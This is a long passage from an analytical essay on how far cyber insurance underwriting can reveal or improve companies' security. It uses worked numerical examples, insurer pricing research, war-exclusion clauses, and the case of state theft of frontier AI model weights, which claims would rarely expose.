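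Correlation is enough for pricing, as long as it lasts. Seymour and Woods accept this for insurers that only collect premiums and pay claims, but say that an insurer offering discounts for security measures needs to understand cause and effect. So does anyone verifying security effort, because a company could raise a score based on customer reviews by answering complaints faster while leaving its servers unpatched.

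Even a correlation that did reflect effort might be little help in judging any one company, because most companies make no claim in a given year. Gallagher Re's data had 1,000 claims among 62,000 companies, or about 1.6%, so suppose that 1.6% of firms claim each year. Suppose also that an underwriter sorts 10,000 firms into fifths by risk, and that the yearly chance of a claim rises evenly from 0.4% in the best fifth to 2.8% in the worst. Firms in the worst fifth are then seven times as likely to claim as those in the best, about the ratio that Gallagher Re reported.

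| Fifth | Yearly chance of a claim | Expected claims from 2,000 firms | Firms with no claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best | 0.4% | 8 | 1,992 |
| Second | 1.0% | 20 | 1,980 |
| Middle | 1.6% | 32 | 1,968 |
| Fourth | 2.2% | 44 | 1,956 |
| Worst | 2.8% | 56 | 1,944 |

The sorting is very valuable to the insurer. If the average claim costs $200,000, a firm in the best fifth should pay $800 a year before the insurer's expenses are added, and one in the worst fifth should pay $5,600. Refusing the worst fifth would avoid 35% of the claims. If attacks are independent, the worst fifth will usually make about 41 to 71 claims and the best about 3 to 14, so chance will rarely hide the difference.

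But a firm in the worst fifth has a 97% chance of making no claim that year. If the insurer refused the whole group, it would turn away 1,944 firms that would have made no claim, and it would still receive 104 of the 160 expected claims from the other firms.

A clean record is even less informative. Suppose an outsider knows only that a firm is in either the best fifth or the worst, and thinks the two equally likely. In a given year, 99.6% of firms in the best fifth and 97.2% of those in the worst make no claim. A claim-free year therefore favours "best" by about 1.02 to 1 (99.6 ÷ 97.2), which should raise the outsider's confidence that the firm is in the best fifth from 50% to 50.6%. If the risks stayed the same, it would take about 28 claim-free years to make "best" twice as likely as "worst". A claim would be much stronger evidence, favouring "worst" by 7 to 1, but few firms would ever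 make one.

Real risks may not rise evenly. Gallagher Re's difficulty in ranking the best four fifths of firms might suggest that they are all equally risky. If they were, and the worst fifth were seven times as risky, the chance of a claim would be about 0.7% for a firm in the best four fifths and 5.1% for one in the worst fifth. A firm in the worst fifth would still have a 95% chance of no claim, and the underwriter could not tell an excellent firm from an ordinary one.

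Figures from At-Bay, cited by Woods and Seymour, show a similar contrast in real claims. Firms that ran their own Microsoft email servers had a claim frequency of 0.19%, compared with 0.07% for firms that used Google's email service. The first group was nearly three times as likely to claim, a difference worth reflecting in premiums across thousands of policies. But more than 99.8% of the firms in each group made no such claim, so a customer choosing between two suppliers would learn very little from their email systems.

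An underwriter can estimate the risk of a pool of companies accurately and still know little about any one of them. A score can place a company in a group with higher or lower average risk, but it can't show where the company stands within that group or how much of the risk reflects the company's own security effort.

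## What underwriting changes and what outsiders learn from it

Even a rough assessment by an underwriter can change how companies behave if the price or offer of cover depends on it. A company that expects to pay less for being careful has a reason to be careful, even if the insurer sometimes misjudges it. The third premise is that insurers act on what they see, and the fourth is that outsiders can learn something from those actions.

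### A discount for effort

Khalili, Naghizadeh and Liu (2018), in *Designing Cyber Insurance Policies*, model how a discount for security would work. A firm chooses how much effort to make, e, and pays a fixed cost for each unit. Before setting the price, the insurer obtains a score of that effort from a questionnaire, a scan or an audit. The score is right on average but contains random error. The contract then consists of a base premium p, a discount α for each unit of score, and the share of any loss that the insurer will pay:

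premium = p − α × score, where score = e + random error

A simplified example shows the effect of the discount. Suppose a firm that puts e units of effort into security expects to lose £100,000 ÷ (1 + e) a year to breaches, and each unit costs £4,000. Its expected loss is £100,000 with no effort, £50,000 with one unit and £20,000 with four, so each unit helps less than the one before. The firm cares only about its average costs, and it buys insurance because a customer requires it.

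The firm's total cost is lowest when a little more effort would save exactly what it costs. At effort level e, a small increase saves £100,000 ÷ (1 + e)² per unit, which equals the £4,000 cost of a unit when e is 4. Breaches then cost £20,000 and effort costs £16,000, for a total of £36,000.

If an insurer pays 80% of every loss and gives no discount, the firm bears only £20,000 ÷ (1 + e), so it stops at about 1.2 units of effort. Expected losses rise to about £44,700, and losses and effort together cost about £49,700. The firm gains nothing from making less effort, because the insurer has to recover its share of the losses through the premium.

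A discount of £3,200 per unit of score solves the problem. It lowers the firm's cost of effort to £800 a unit, so the firm chooses four units again. The insurer can afford the discount because, at four units, the last unit of effort saves it £3,200 in expected claims. With a base premium of £28,800, the firm gets £12,800 off and pays £16,000, which covers the insurer's expected claims if we ignore its expenses.

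Errors in the score make a large discount costly. If the score is typically off by five units and the discount is £3,200 a unit, the error typically moves the premium by £16,000, as much as the average premium. A firm that dislikes uncertainty would want compensation for this, and in the model of Khalili and colleagues the compensation grows with the square of both the discount and the error. An insurer with an inaccurate score therefore offers a smaller discount, and one whose score is pure noise offers none.

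Adjusting a firm's premium after it makes claims is a poor substitute for assessing its security directly. Khalili, Zhang and Liu conclude in *Effective Premium Discrimination for Designing Cyber Insurance Policies with Rare Losses* that this kind of screening does not increase security effort when losses are rare. This makes sense if even a careless firm will probably go years without a claim.

Khalili, Naghizadeh and Liu prove that even if an insurer scores security perfectly, insurance never raises a single firm's effort above what it would choose uninsured. The premium discount can at most restore effort that the insurance reduced. An uninsured, risk-averse firm works harder on security than its average losses justify because it fears an unusually bad year. Once an insurer takes on most of that risk, the firm has less to fear, and the insurer has no reason to pay for the extra effort.

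### Effort that protects other people

The result can change when firms depend on each other's security. Suppose two firms face the same costs as before, and each unit of effort by one protects the other as much as half a unit of the other's own effort. Without insurance, each relies partly on the other and makes about 2.7 units of effort, although the pair would do best at about 3.4 each. An insurer that covers both firms can require the higher level from each and assure it that the other will do the same. Khalili and colleagues call this "selling commitment", and it is their main reason for thinking that insurance could improve security overall.

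This result requires a good score and an insurer that covers both firms. If the score is useless and the firms dislike uncertainty, insurance lowers their combined effort. The insurer's profit in the model also depends on having no competitor. If a firm refuses the contract, the insurer demands little effort from its insured neighbour, and the firm that refused would presumably go to another insurer if it could. Pain and Romanosky say that contracts of this kind are not yet used commercially.

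Much of the harm from a breach may fall on people whom no insurance policy compensates. Suppose that breaches also cost these people an average of £900,000 ÷ (1 + e) a year. The efficient effort is then about 14.8 units. Raising effort from four units to that level would cost the firm another £43,000 a year but cut total expected harm, including the firm's own losses, from £200,000 to about £63,000 a year.

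The insurer still sets its discount to get four units of effort from the firm, because it pays for none of the outside harm. Raising the discount from £3,200 to £3,920 a unit would get the firm to 14.8 units, but the last unit of effort would then save the insurer only £320. The insurer would have to recover the difference through a higher base premium, and the firm's yearly cost for losses and effort would rise from £36,000 to about £65,600. Any competitor that offered the four-unit contract would win the customer.

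An insurer can therefore measure and reward effort correctly and still leave a firm's security far below what its neighbours need. The engineering firm with the stolen drawings had a milder version of this problem, since its own loss was uninsured. A theft of model weights could cause both an uninsured loss to the firm and harm to others. Lawsuits and fines can narrow the gap by making the firm, and sometimes its insurer, pay for harm to others. *Modeling and Pricing Cyber Insurance* (2022), a survey of mathematical models, reports that in most of them insurance gives firms no added incentive to protect themselves. It suggests that regulators may have to use fines and rebates, compulsory insurance or minimum levels of security spending.

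### Raising the score without the effort

So far the firm could raise its score only by working harder. Suppose it can also raise its score by one unit for every £1,000 it spends on changes that prevent no breaches, such as correcting harmless settings that a scanner reads. Suppose too that the insurer gives no further discount for scores above four.

The firm bears a fifth of its own losses, so it still makes some real effort. But it stops at about 1.6 units of real effort and buys the other 2.4 units of its score. The insurer sees a score of four and charges £16,000, although expected claims are about £31,000.

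An insurer that discovers this could raise the base premium for everyone, but honest firms would then pay for other firms' false scores. It could also cut the discount to £1,000 a unit, so that buying points no longer pays. Real effort would then stay at about 1.6, because such a small discount does little to encourage it. The only good remedy is to make the score harder to fake, so that a false point costs more than £3,200 and the firm has no reason to buy one.

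A year of scan results or a direct connection to a firm's login system is probably harder to fake than a ticked box on a form. An insurer that relies on the form has to keep its discounts small or back them with the threat of refusing a claim.

### What insurers charge for

Actual pricing formulas look something like the model. Romanosky and colleagues found one in American insurers' filings that calculates the premium by multiplying a base rate by factors for the limit, the retention, the applicant's security and other features. Other insurers used simpler pricing. Romanosky's summary for the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, describes schedules that range from a flat rate to formulas that account for particular security controls.

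*Does Insurance Have a Future in Governing Cybersecurity?* (Woods and Moore, 2020) reports that 45% of the pricing formulas in that research ignored information security altogether. So Woods's earlier description of the same research, that most insurers left security out of the price, was slightly too strong. An insurer whose formula includes a security factor may still set it badly. Romanosky (2022), in slides published by the US Department of Labor, says that insurers don't know which controls reduce risk the most.

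Underwriters in London told Woods and Moore that they gave discounts for an applicant's security as a whole and could not say what any single control was worth. One said, "it is not like a 10% discount if you take good logs". Insurers in Sweden said better controls earned a discount, but many did not give one in practice.

These discounts are usually much too small to pay for the security they reward. In Pain and Romanosky's example, a company would save $10,000 on its premium by making a $100,000 investment. In the simplified case above, the discount had to cover 80% of the cost of effort. A discount that covered only 10%, or £400 a unit, would raise the firm's effort from 1.24 units to 1.36. Woods and Moore suspect that most discounts go to firms that would have had the controls anyway, just as cinemas' student discounts go to people who would have gone to university anyway.

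Dingchen Ning's analysis of broker data from 2019 to 2022 provides better evidence. Security scores from outside vendors made no meaningful difference to premiums. Insurers mainly limited their exposure by capping the amount of cover, especially for large firms. An applicant's answers to the broker's security survey helped predict whether it obtained cover, but its outside score did not. Pain and Romanosky add that many insurers may not have had access to the scores, and that vendors sometimes revise a score after an incident, which makes past scores look more useful than they were at the time. With those reservations, the data suggest that insurers used firms' own answers to decide whom to cover and barely used outside scores to set premiums.

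The law may be partly to blame. Seymour and Woods asked American regulators to ensure that rules against rebates, which restrict what an insurer may offer to attract customers, do not prevent discounts for reducing risk. They also asked for faster approval of new prices in states where insurers must file them first. They were speaking for Coalition, which wants to offer such discounts, but a security factor that takes a year to approve could easily be out of date by the time insurers can use it.

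### Stricter requirements after 2020

Insurers can also refuse to cover a firm until it meets a standard, which gives the firm a stronger reason to improve, but only up to that standard. In the simplified case, an insurer that could see effort might reject any firm below four units. A firm at three would have to add a unit or lose its customer. A firm at six would have no reason to stay there, because each unit above four costs £4,000 and saves it less than £800 in losses it bears itself.

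Before 2020, underwriters had little power to demand such things. Brokers steered applicants towards the easiest forms, and underwriters told Woods and Moore they hoped for a shortage of insurance so they could ask harder questions. Major attacks made little difference. In a 2017 survey of 395 insurance professionals, only 15% said events such as the WannaCry ransomware outbreak had affected underwriting moderately or significantly, and 45% said they had not affected it at all.

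The ransomware losses of 2020 led insurers to raise prices sharply in 2021 and 2022 and to begin insisting on measures such as multi-factor authentication, probably because they were now paying for the losses. Pain and Romanosky estimate that total premiums grew by 27% a year between 2014 and 2022, but by only 7% a year after adjusting for price changes. This implies that the price of the same cover roughly quadrupled. From 2022 to 2025, premiums grew by 7% a year, or 15% after the same adjustment, so prices fell by about a fifth, to about three times their 2014 level.

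Many applicants say that they improved their security in order to qualify. Pain and Romanosky collected three surveys:

| Survey by | What the company sells | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| Delinea | Login and access security | 96% bought at least one security product before an insurer approved them |
| Sophos | Security products | 76% invested more in security in order to apply for cover |
| At-Bay | Insurance and monitoring | More than 70% considered cyber cover important or critical and had raised security spending in the past year |

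All three companies benefit if people believe that insurance drives security spending. The firms were describing their own motives, and some would have bought the products anyway. Buying a product also takes less effort than running it well, as shown by the Akira victims who had security software but did not monitor it. Even so, 96% and 76% are large shares, and at least some of these firms were probably right about why they spent the money.

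Two cases show how underwriting puts pressure on companies to improve their security. A veterinary company had immature security and could get only limited cover. Its insurer, Resilience, gave it a list of priorities, and the company added controls on administrator accounts and hired outside specialists to watch for intrusions. Allianz turned away an airport that had weak backups, little control over its suppliers and no multi-factor authentication for remote access. Both accounts come from the insurers, which are unlikely to publicize cases in which they accepted an applicant with weak security.

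Nobody seems to have measured whether insurers relaxed their requirements once prices began to fall, but there are good reasons to think some did. An underwriter who needs revenue is less likely to reject an applicant whom a competitor will accept, and a percentage discount is worth less when the premium is lower. But a firm that installed multi-factor authentication to get cover in 2021 is unlikely to remove it because cover became cheaper in 2024, and external scans have made some requirements easy for insurers to keep. Most likely, old requirements survived and insurers found it harder to add new ones.

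### Insurers as private regulators

The hope that insurers would regulate security is almost as old as cyber insurance. In 2001 the security expert Bruce Schneier imagined that every organisation would buy insurance for its network and pay less if it replaced insecure software. From 2012, official reports in the United States and the European Union predicted that insurance contracts would prescribe security controls.

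The argument for this is reasonable. An insurer loses money when its customers are careless, sees many firms instead of one, and can change its requirements without waiting for a legislature. In a contribution to the study by Pain and Romanosky, David Pym of University College London and Henry Skeoch of the insurer Beazley write that insurers could act as "decentralised enforcers of good security governance". They say this role is clearest when insurers have full information about threats and weaknesses and can steer what policyholders spend. In practice, they add, firms often know more about their own security than insurers do and may resist disclosing it. Insurers have learned to reward safety before, though they took years in the late 1800s to discover that sprinklers reduced fire claims and to offer discounts for them.

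Woods and Moore tested five things that insurers were supposed to do: assess security, reward it, require it in contracts, help after a breach, and produce knowledge about what works. They found good evidence only that insurers helped after a breach. Insurers assessed applicants, but often superficially. Rewards were small, and contracts contained few security obligations. In the early 2000s, one insurer had closed its subsidiary for research into information losses, and Woods and Moore knew of no successor.

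They also explain why insurers might never do much more. An insurer covers only part of the harm from a breach, so a control is nearly always worth more to the firm than to the insurer, and a sensible firm would already have bought any control worth the money. (Khalili and colleagues reach their limit on effort by similar reasoning.) The exception is security that also protects other policyholders, but none of the nine underwriters Woods and Moore interviewed mentioned it.

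Brokers have another reason to resist security obligations. They usually earn a percentage of the premium, so they gain more from negotiating wide cover at a high price than a cheaper policy with strict conditions. Insurers also need customers to believe that they will pay claims. An insurer that rejected every claim from a firm with an unpatched server would pay out less but soon lose customers.

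The payment card industry shows what stronger private regulation requires. Card companies jointly enforce detailed security standards, and a shop that refuses to comply can lose the ability to take cards. Insurers that agreed on a common standard in the same way would probably break competition law. Even in the card industry, firms began to doubt that compliance was worth the money, because after nearly every major theft of card data, investigators found that the victim had broken the rules.

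Woods and Moore wrote before the stricter requirements took full effect, and some of their evidence is now dated. They thought insurers could hardly punish firms for neglecting basic security, but two years later Travelers got ICS to give up its policy over multi-factor authentication. Their conclusion about prevention has held up better. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Enhancing Cyber Resilience Through Insurance* (2025) found that most policies still encouraged firms to manage the consequences of a breach more than to prevent one.

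The evidence on both sides is consistent with insurers acting as regulators in a limited way. They have pushed many firms to adopt a few common controls, mostly by threatening to deny them coverage and mostly when insurance was scarce. They have done little to reward security above that level.

### What an outsider sees

Suppose a hospital is choosing a company to store its patient records, and the company says it has cyber insurance. An underwriter has looked at the company's security, or at least at its application form. The hospital would like to know what the underwriter thought, but it can't see the file, which the company has good reason to keep private because a list of its weaknesses would help an attacker. Refusals are private too. Allianz did not name the airport it rejected, so an airline that shares data with that airport learned nothing from the decision.

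The hospital can ask for a certificate of insurance, which usually names the insurer and gives the limit and the dates. It could also ask what the company pays, though it would probably not get an answer. The premium would be hard to interpret in any case. Suppose an insurer multiplies a base rate of $50,000 by factors for the limit, the retention and the applicant's security:

| | Base rate | Limit factor | Retention factor | Security factor | Premium |
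|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firm A | $50,000 | 1.5 | 0.8 | 0.9 | $54,000 |
| Firm B | $50,000 | 1.5 | 0.6 | 1.2 | $54,000 |

The underwriter thinks Firm A has good security and Firm B has poor security. Firm B pays the same premium as Firm A because it has agreed to bear more of each loss itself. Someone who knew only the premium and the limit could not tell the two firms apart.

Knowing a firm's retention would not reliably tell outsiders how careful the firm is, because a high retention can have several causes. In theory, a careful firm chooses a high retention because it expects few losses. But an insurer may also impose one on a firm that it distrusts. Some insurers reduce the retention for policyholders who follow their security advice, so a high retention may also mean that the firm ignored the advice.

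The coverage limit is also hard to interpret. A high limit might mean that an insurer was willing to risk a lot of money on the firm, or only that the firm wanted more cover. In Ning's data, small firms that had recently suffered an incident obtained higher limits than others, perhaps because they had learned how much a breach could cost. Insurers also capped the cover of large firms to protect themselves against one event that hits many customers at once, so a low limit may be weak evidence about the firm itself.

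### Towers and captives

When several insurers cover a large company in layers, called a tower, they often depend on information the lead insurer collected. A company's claim that ten insurers cover it for a total of $100 million may therefore reflect fewer than ten separate judgements of its security. Suppose that each of five insurers has a 30% chance of missing a serious weakness. If they investigate independently, the chance that all five miss it is about 0.2%. If the other four follow the lead insurer, that chance is 30%.

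The other insurers in a tower can each have good reason to follow the lead insurer. An insurer near the top pays only if a loss exceeds the layers below, and it earns only a small part of the total premium, so a thorough inspection could cost it more than it would save. It may also care little about everyday security, as long as a catastrophic loss seems unlikely. The number of insurers in a tower therefore indicates how much money backs the company, but may be a poor guide to how many people have checked its security.

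Some companies insure themselves through a captive, an insurance company that they own. The group that owns the captive still bears the losses, so it keeps its full reason to prevent them. But an outsider learns nothing from the captive's willingness to provide cover, because the company has in effect accepted its own application. The arrangement can be hard to recognise, since an ordinary insurer sometimes issues the policy and passes most of the risk back to the captive. The certificate then carries the name of an insurer that has little money at stake. If the captive buys reinsurance, the reinsurer may do some checking, but outsiders won't see it.

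### Whether a policy shows basic hygiene

The most modest claim for insurance as a public signal is that an insured firm has met a minimum security standard. Seymour and Woods told regulators that a growing number of people believe a policy "can serve as a proxy indicator" of basic cyber hygiene, such as routine patching and backups. Their presentation for the insurer Coalition gave no evidence for this belief, and insurers benefit if regulators share it.

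A signal works only if it is harder or more expensive for a weak firm to send than for a strong one. Woods makes this argument about warranties on security products, which cost more to offer if the product fails often. Insurance would work the same way if weak firms paid much more or could not get cover. Prices barely varied with outside scores in Ning's data, so the signal would have to come mostly from insurers refusing cover.

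How much outsiders can learn from refusals depends on which firms apply. In a hypothetical group of 1,000 large firms, 800 meet a basic standard and 200 do not, and insurers accept every applicant that meets the standard.

| Firms that apply | Weak applicants refused | Insured firms that meet the standard | Insured firms that do not | Share that meet it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65% of both groups | Nine in ten | 520 | 13 | 98% |
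| 65% of both groups | Half | 520 | 65 | 89% |
| 60% of good firms, 90% of weak ones | One in three | 480 | 120 | 80% |

In the first row, a policy is strong evidence of basic security hygiene. In the last row, it is no evidence that a firm meets the standard, because 80% of insured firms meet it, the same share as among all firms. Insurers there still refuse a third of weak applicants, but weak firms are more likely to apply, and the two effects cancel out.

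The last row is plausible, since riskier firms were more likely to have insurance in Ning's data, the opposite of what the hygiene claim predicts. The data cover one broker's clients, and most of the period came before or during the change in requirements, so the pattern may be different now.

A weak firm can also keep applying to insurers until one accepts it. If each insurer independently refuses nine in ten weak applicants, a weak firm that applies to ten has about a 65% chance of being accepted by at least one. Real insurers often refuse for the same reasons, which lowers that chance, though a broker who knows which insurer asks the fewest questions raises it.

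Some firms buy cyber insurance mainly because their contracts require it. A customer that demands cover from a supplier may simply want to know that there will be money to pay for a breach, which has little to do with how likely a breach is. The Institute for Security and Technology says that most Fortune 500 companies have cover, so having it doesn't distinguish one of the largest firms from another. Outsiders also learn little when one of these firms has no cover, because they can't tell whether insurers turned it down or it decided it could afford its own losses.

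An outsider can learn more by asking which insurer issued the policy and what that insurer requires. A current policy is good evidence that a firm uses multi-factor authentication for remote access if the insurer refuses applicants without it, checks for it through a connection to the firm's login system, and keeps checking during the year. If the insurer relies on a form, the policy shows only that someone at the firm answered yes, as happened at ICS.

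## Why state-level attacks escape the insurer's view

The evidence so far mostly concerns detected attacks by criminals who want money. The fifth premise is that we could also learn something from it about a frontier lab's chances against an intelligence service.

### How capable the attackers are

*Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by the research organisation RAND, sorts attacks into five operational capacity categories, OC1 to OC5, based on what an attacker can spend on a single operation. The categories draw on interviews with 31 experts.

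| Category | People and time | Budget | Who runs such operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One person with limited expertise, for days | Up to $1,000 | Hobbyists |
| OC2 | One capable person, for weeks | Up to $10,000 | Lone professionals, and criminal groups in untargeted attacks |
| OC3 | Ten experienced people, for months, or one insider | Up to $1 million | Well-known criminal groups, industrial spies, disgruntled employees |
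| OC4 | 100 specialists, for a year, with a state's resources | Up to $10 million | Many intelligence agencies |
| OC5 | 1,000 specialists, for years, with a state's resources | Up to $1 billion | The most capable states, for a handful of top priorities |

Most insured crime probably belongs in OC2 and OC3. A ransomware gang that searches the internet for any company with a vulnerable VPN device is running something close to an OC2 operation, and a gang that spends months on one large company is running an OC3 operation. State-level attackers are OC4 and OC5. RAND estimates that the leading states can run more than 100 OC4 operations a year.

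RAND also defined five security levels, SL1 to SL5, each meant to stop most operations in the category with the same number. Each level includes all the controls of the levels below it. Much of what insurers ask about is in SL1, including multi-factor authentication, backups and security software on devices. SL3 adds a programme to catch disloyal insiders. SL4 adds measures that insurers have no reason to ask about on an ordinary application form, such as hardware that limits how fast data can leave the system holding the weights. An intruder could copy one terabyte of weights in about 17 minutes at a gigabyte a second, but would need more than three years at 10 kilobytes a second.

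SL5 requires storage on a completely isolated network and eight independent layers of security. RAND said in 2024 that nobody could yet achieve it. RAND's later study, *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers*, proposes a design for purpose-built SL5 facilities.

*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) reproduces the attacker categories word for word. It renames the original levels "weight security levels" and adds a parallel set for algorithmic insights, the techniques and know-how that a lab uses to build its models.

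### Whether a policy covers a state's attack

A war exclusion removes cover for war and, in newer wordings, for some state-backed cyber operations. If it removed cover for every attack by a state, the insurer would have no financial reason to ask whether a client could withstand one.

Insurers wrote the older war exclusions with armies in mind. NotPetya, a destructive program that spread around the world in 2017 and that Western governments blamed on Russia, tested whether those exclusions applied to cyberattacks. Merck, an American drugmaker, sued when its property insurers used a war exclusion to deny its claim, and a New Jersey court ruled for Merck. According to a legal commentary on JD Supra, unclear wording now posed significant risks to both insurers and policyholders.

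In August 2022, Lloyd's told its underwriters to exclude certain state-backed attacks from cyber policies starting or renewing from 31 March 2023. According to Latham & Watkins' *War Exclusion Developments in Cyber Insurance Policies* (2023), policies had to exclude attacks that significantly impair a state's ability to function or its security capabilities. They also had to set out how the insurer and policyholder would decide whether a state was responsible.

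Lloyd's was mainly worried about a single attack causing losses for thousands of policyholders. In *State backed cyber attack wordings* (2024), it acknowledged that not every state-backed attack poses that danger. It sorted the market's clauses into seven types and still allows four of them. The last column below gives the likely result if a state quietly copied one company's files in peacetime.

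| Type | What the clause excludes | Quiet theft from one company |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | All state-backed attacks | Excluded |
| 2 | Attacks in a war, and attacks that significantly impair a state | Covered, unless the theft seriously harms a state's security |
| 3 | As Type 2, but losses outside the impaired state stay covered if there is no war | As Type 2, with an exception for systems in other countries |
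| 5 | As Type 2 or 3, but the test for impairment is whether a state responds with force and whether infrastructure fails widely | Probably covered |

The types differ by only a few words. The Lloyd's Market Association's *War and Cyber Operation Exclusion No. 1* (2023), a Type 1 clause, excludes every cyber operation, which it defines as a state's use of a computer system to disrupt another system or to "copy, remove, manipulate" or destroy information. A lab whose policy has this clause would not be covered if a state stole its weights.

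The association's *War and Cyber Operation Exclusion No. 4*, a Type 3 clause, uses the same definition but excludes a peacetime operation only if it makes a country an "impacted state". To do that, the operation must have a major detrimental effect on the country's security or defence, or on its functioning by disrupting an essential service. Stealing an engineering firm's drawings would normally do neither, so the firm could still claim the cost of investigators and lawyers.

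A frontier lab is a harder case. If a rival state could use the stolen model to find flaws in American military systems, the insurer could argue that the theft had badly harmed American security. That argument becomes stronger as the theft becomes more dangerous. The clause also has an exception for computer systems outside the impacted state, so the same theft might be excluded if the intruders copied the weights from a server in Texas but covered if they copied them from one in Norway.

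Some insurers have largely removed this difficulty. The Lloyd's Market Association's *Cyber War Clauses* (2025), a list of wordings the association has checked against the Lloyd's rules, notes that in several the exclusion for impacted states does not apply when an operation affects only the policyholder. Three of these are from AIG and one from Zurich. The only Type 1 wordings on the list are two versions of Exclusion No. 1. Munich Re's *War and Cyber Operation Exclusion* (2023) defines a cyber operation as disrupting, denying, degrading, manipulating or destroying information, but not copying it, so the exclusion may not apply to pure espionage.

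The list doesn't show how often insurers use each wording, but Insurance Journal's *Lloyd's Cyber War Exclusions* (2023) reported that No. 4 was the most popular of the association's revised clauses. The association still listed it in March 2026. Even very small policies now carry some restriction of this kind. For example, Beazley's *Insured Policy Schedule* (2026), which the British Kendo Association posted online, includes a war endorsement in a policy that costs £124 a year.

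To rely on an exclusion, an insurer must also show that a state was responsible. Under the model clauses, the insurer and the policyholder consider whatever reasonable evidence they have, which may include an official accusation by the government of the country where the computers are. Intelligence services try not to leave evidence, and governments may take years to accuse anyone. *Whither War and Cyber Operation Exclusions?* (Insurance Journal, 2023) points out that at least one clause also seems not to cover attacks by patriotic hackers who act without a state's direction or control. An insurer could therefore have to pay for an attack that a state carried out or welcomed.

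Many policies would cover at least part of a state's espionage against a single company, so war exclusions are a smaller obstacle than they first appear. But the insurer may still limit how much it could lose, because the association's *War Cyber Operation Exclusion No. 2* lets it set separate coverage limits for state operations that fall outside the exclusion. An insurer that offers a lab $50 million of cover in general but only $1 million for these operations has little reason to investigate the lab's defences against them.

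### What the theft would cost the insurer

Even with full cover, the theft of a model might cost the insurer very little. Policies don't usually cover the value of data, and there is nothing to restore when the thief copies the model and leaves the original intact.

Suppose a lab discovers that a state has copied one of its models, and that losing its lead over competitors will cost the lab $1 billion. The lab spends $12 million on investigators and lawyers. If its retention is $10 million, the insurer pays $2 million.

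Suppose also that such a theft has a 10% chance of happening each year, and that isolating the weights would halve the chance for $20 million a year. The isolation would reduce the lab's own expected losses by about $50 million a year, so the lab should pay for it anyway. It would save the insurer only $100,000 a year, so the insurer has no reason to offer a larger discount than that, or to spend more than that checking whether the lab has done it. The gap would be much wider if it included harm to everyone else, which insurers also leave out of their discounts.

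Coverage can depend on whose secrets are stolen. AIG's *Security and Privacy Coverage Section* (2013), an old form, includes other companies' trade secrets in its definition of the information it protects. If a cloud provider with such a policy lost a lab's weights and the lab sued, the policy might help the provider pay the costs of the lawsuit. The provider's insurer could then have more money at stake than the lab's own insurer, although the provider's contract with the lab might cap its liability. Exclusions that mention trade secrets can also be narrower than they seem. A form from Beazley (2021) excludes the misappropriation of trade secrets by or for the policyholder, which is aimed at policyholders who steal from others.

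The SolarWinds attack shows that insured losses can be a poor measure of national harm. The United States attributed the attack to Russian foreign intelligence. The intruders reached several American government departments as well as private companies, but the expected insurance claims were mostly for investigation costs. Government departments don't normally buy commercial cyber insurance, so whatever the spies learned from them would not appear in any insurer's records.

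Insurers' payouts would be a poor measure of the harm done by espionage. If 1,000 insured companies each spent $150,000 on investigators and had a $100,000 retention, insurers would pay $50 million in total, whether the spies had found nothing of interest or had read the government's negotiating positions for the next five years.

Insurers have since changed their policies in ways that could make the insured cost of a similar attack even smaller. The schedule in Chubb's *Cyber ERM V2.2 Policy Documents* (2022) separately lists widespread attacks through software suppliers and widespread attacks on previously unknown flaws, so the insurer can offer less cover for them. Under Exclusion No. 4, insurers could also argue that an attack on so many government departments had harmed national security, and refuse to pay the American companies it affected.

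State espionage can still be very expensive for insurers. Henderson, Solomko and colleagues (2026), in *Simplifying Cyber Cat(astrophe)s with Cyber Kittens*, say that the data breach at the hotel company Marriott, which American officials blamed on Chinese intelligence, probably exhausted a $350 million tower of insurance. But the intruders had taken guests' personal records, which led to notifications, regulators' investigations and lawsuits. Model weights belong to the lab, so no law requires it to notify millions of people when someone copies them.

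A lab could also make a large claim if it shut down its services to remove the intruders. Beazley's policy for the kendo association lists "Voluntary Shutdown Coverage" among its endorsements, and a lab with similar cover might recover some of its lost income. That would give its insurer more reason to care about intrusions, though mainly those the lab discovers and has to shut down to remove.

### Thefts that nobody notices

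Unlike a ransomware gang, a spy who has copied a model gains nothing by announcing the theft, and a lab that finds out may remove the spy's access to the next model. RAND says most intrusions by advanced attackers last for years before anyone discovers them. Many of the national security experts it consulted said that the vast majority of the well-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public.

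Because undetected thefts produce no claims, a lab with poor monitoring may look safer than one with good monitoring. Suppose Lab A has a 10% chance each year that a state copies its weights, and would notice 80% of such thefts. Lab B has a 30% chance but would notice only 5%. The chance that a theft leads to a claim in a given year is then 8% for Lab A and 1.5% for Lab B. Lab B is three times as likely to lose its weights, but judged by claims it would look more than five times as safe. An insurer that set prices from claims alone would therefore charge Lab A more because it detects more of its thefts.

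A lab may still discover a theft later, perhaps because a government agency warns it or a copy of its model turns up elsewhere. The policy in force at the time of discovery may then pay. Beazley's 2021 form excludes earlier incidents if certain senior people knew of them, or could have foreseen a claim from them, before a specified date. That exclusion would not apply to a theft that nobody could have known about. Other policies have a retroactive date and usually don't cover anything that happened before it.

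Late claims are poor evidence of current security. If a state copies a lab's weights in 2026 and the lab finds out in 2030, the claim reflects the lab's defences in 2026. The insurer that pays may not be the one that assessed those defences.

### Too few cases, and attackers who change their route

An insurer needs many similar events to estimate how often they happen, and there are only a handful of frontier labs. Suppose there are five, and none has reported a state stealing its weights in five years. If labs always noticed such thefts, that record would rule out a yearly risk above about 11% per lab, at 95% confidence. If they noticed only one theft in five, that limit would rise to about 56%. With so much uncertainty, an insurer could not set a sensible price, and a verifier could not conclude from the record that the labs are safe.

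Statisticians can sometimes estimate the frequency of very large events from smaller ones. Henderson and colleagues applied this method to cyber insurance claims from 2020 to 2024. They used a language model to find more than 150 events that had each affected at least two companies, and ranked them by number of victims. The sizes were consistent with a power law, a pattern also found in earthquakes. Each tenfold increase in size made an event five to seven times less likely. They estimated that an event 100 times as large as the biggest in their data would happen about once in 206 years and cause losses of $100 billion to $250 billion.

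This method is promising for estimating the risk of another NotPetya, but it can't help much with stolen weights. It measures an event by its number of victims, so a theft from one lab would be too small to enter the data, however much damage the stolen model later did. It also relies on insurance claims, which an undetected theft doesn't produce. Henderson and colleagues say their model doesn't address which states are likely to attack.

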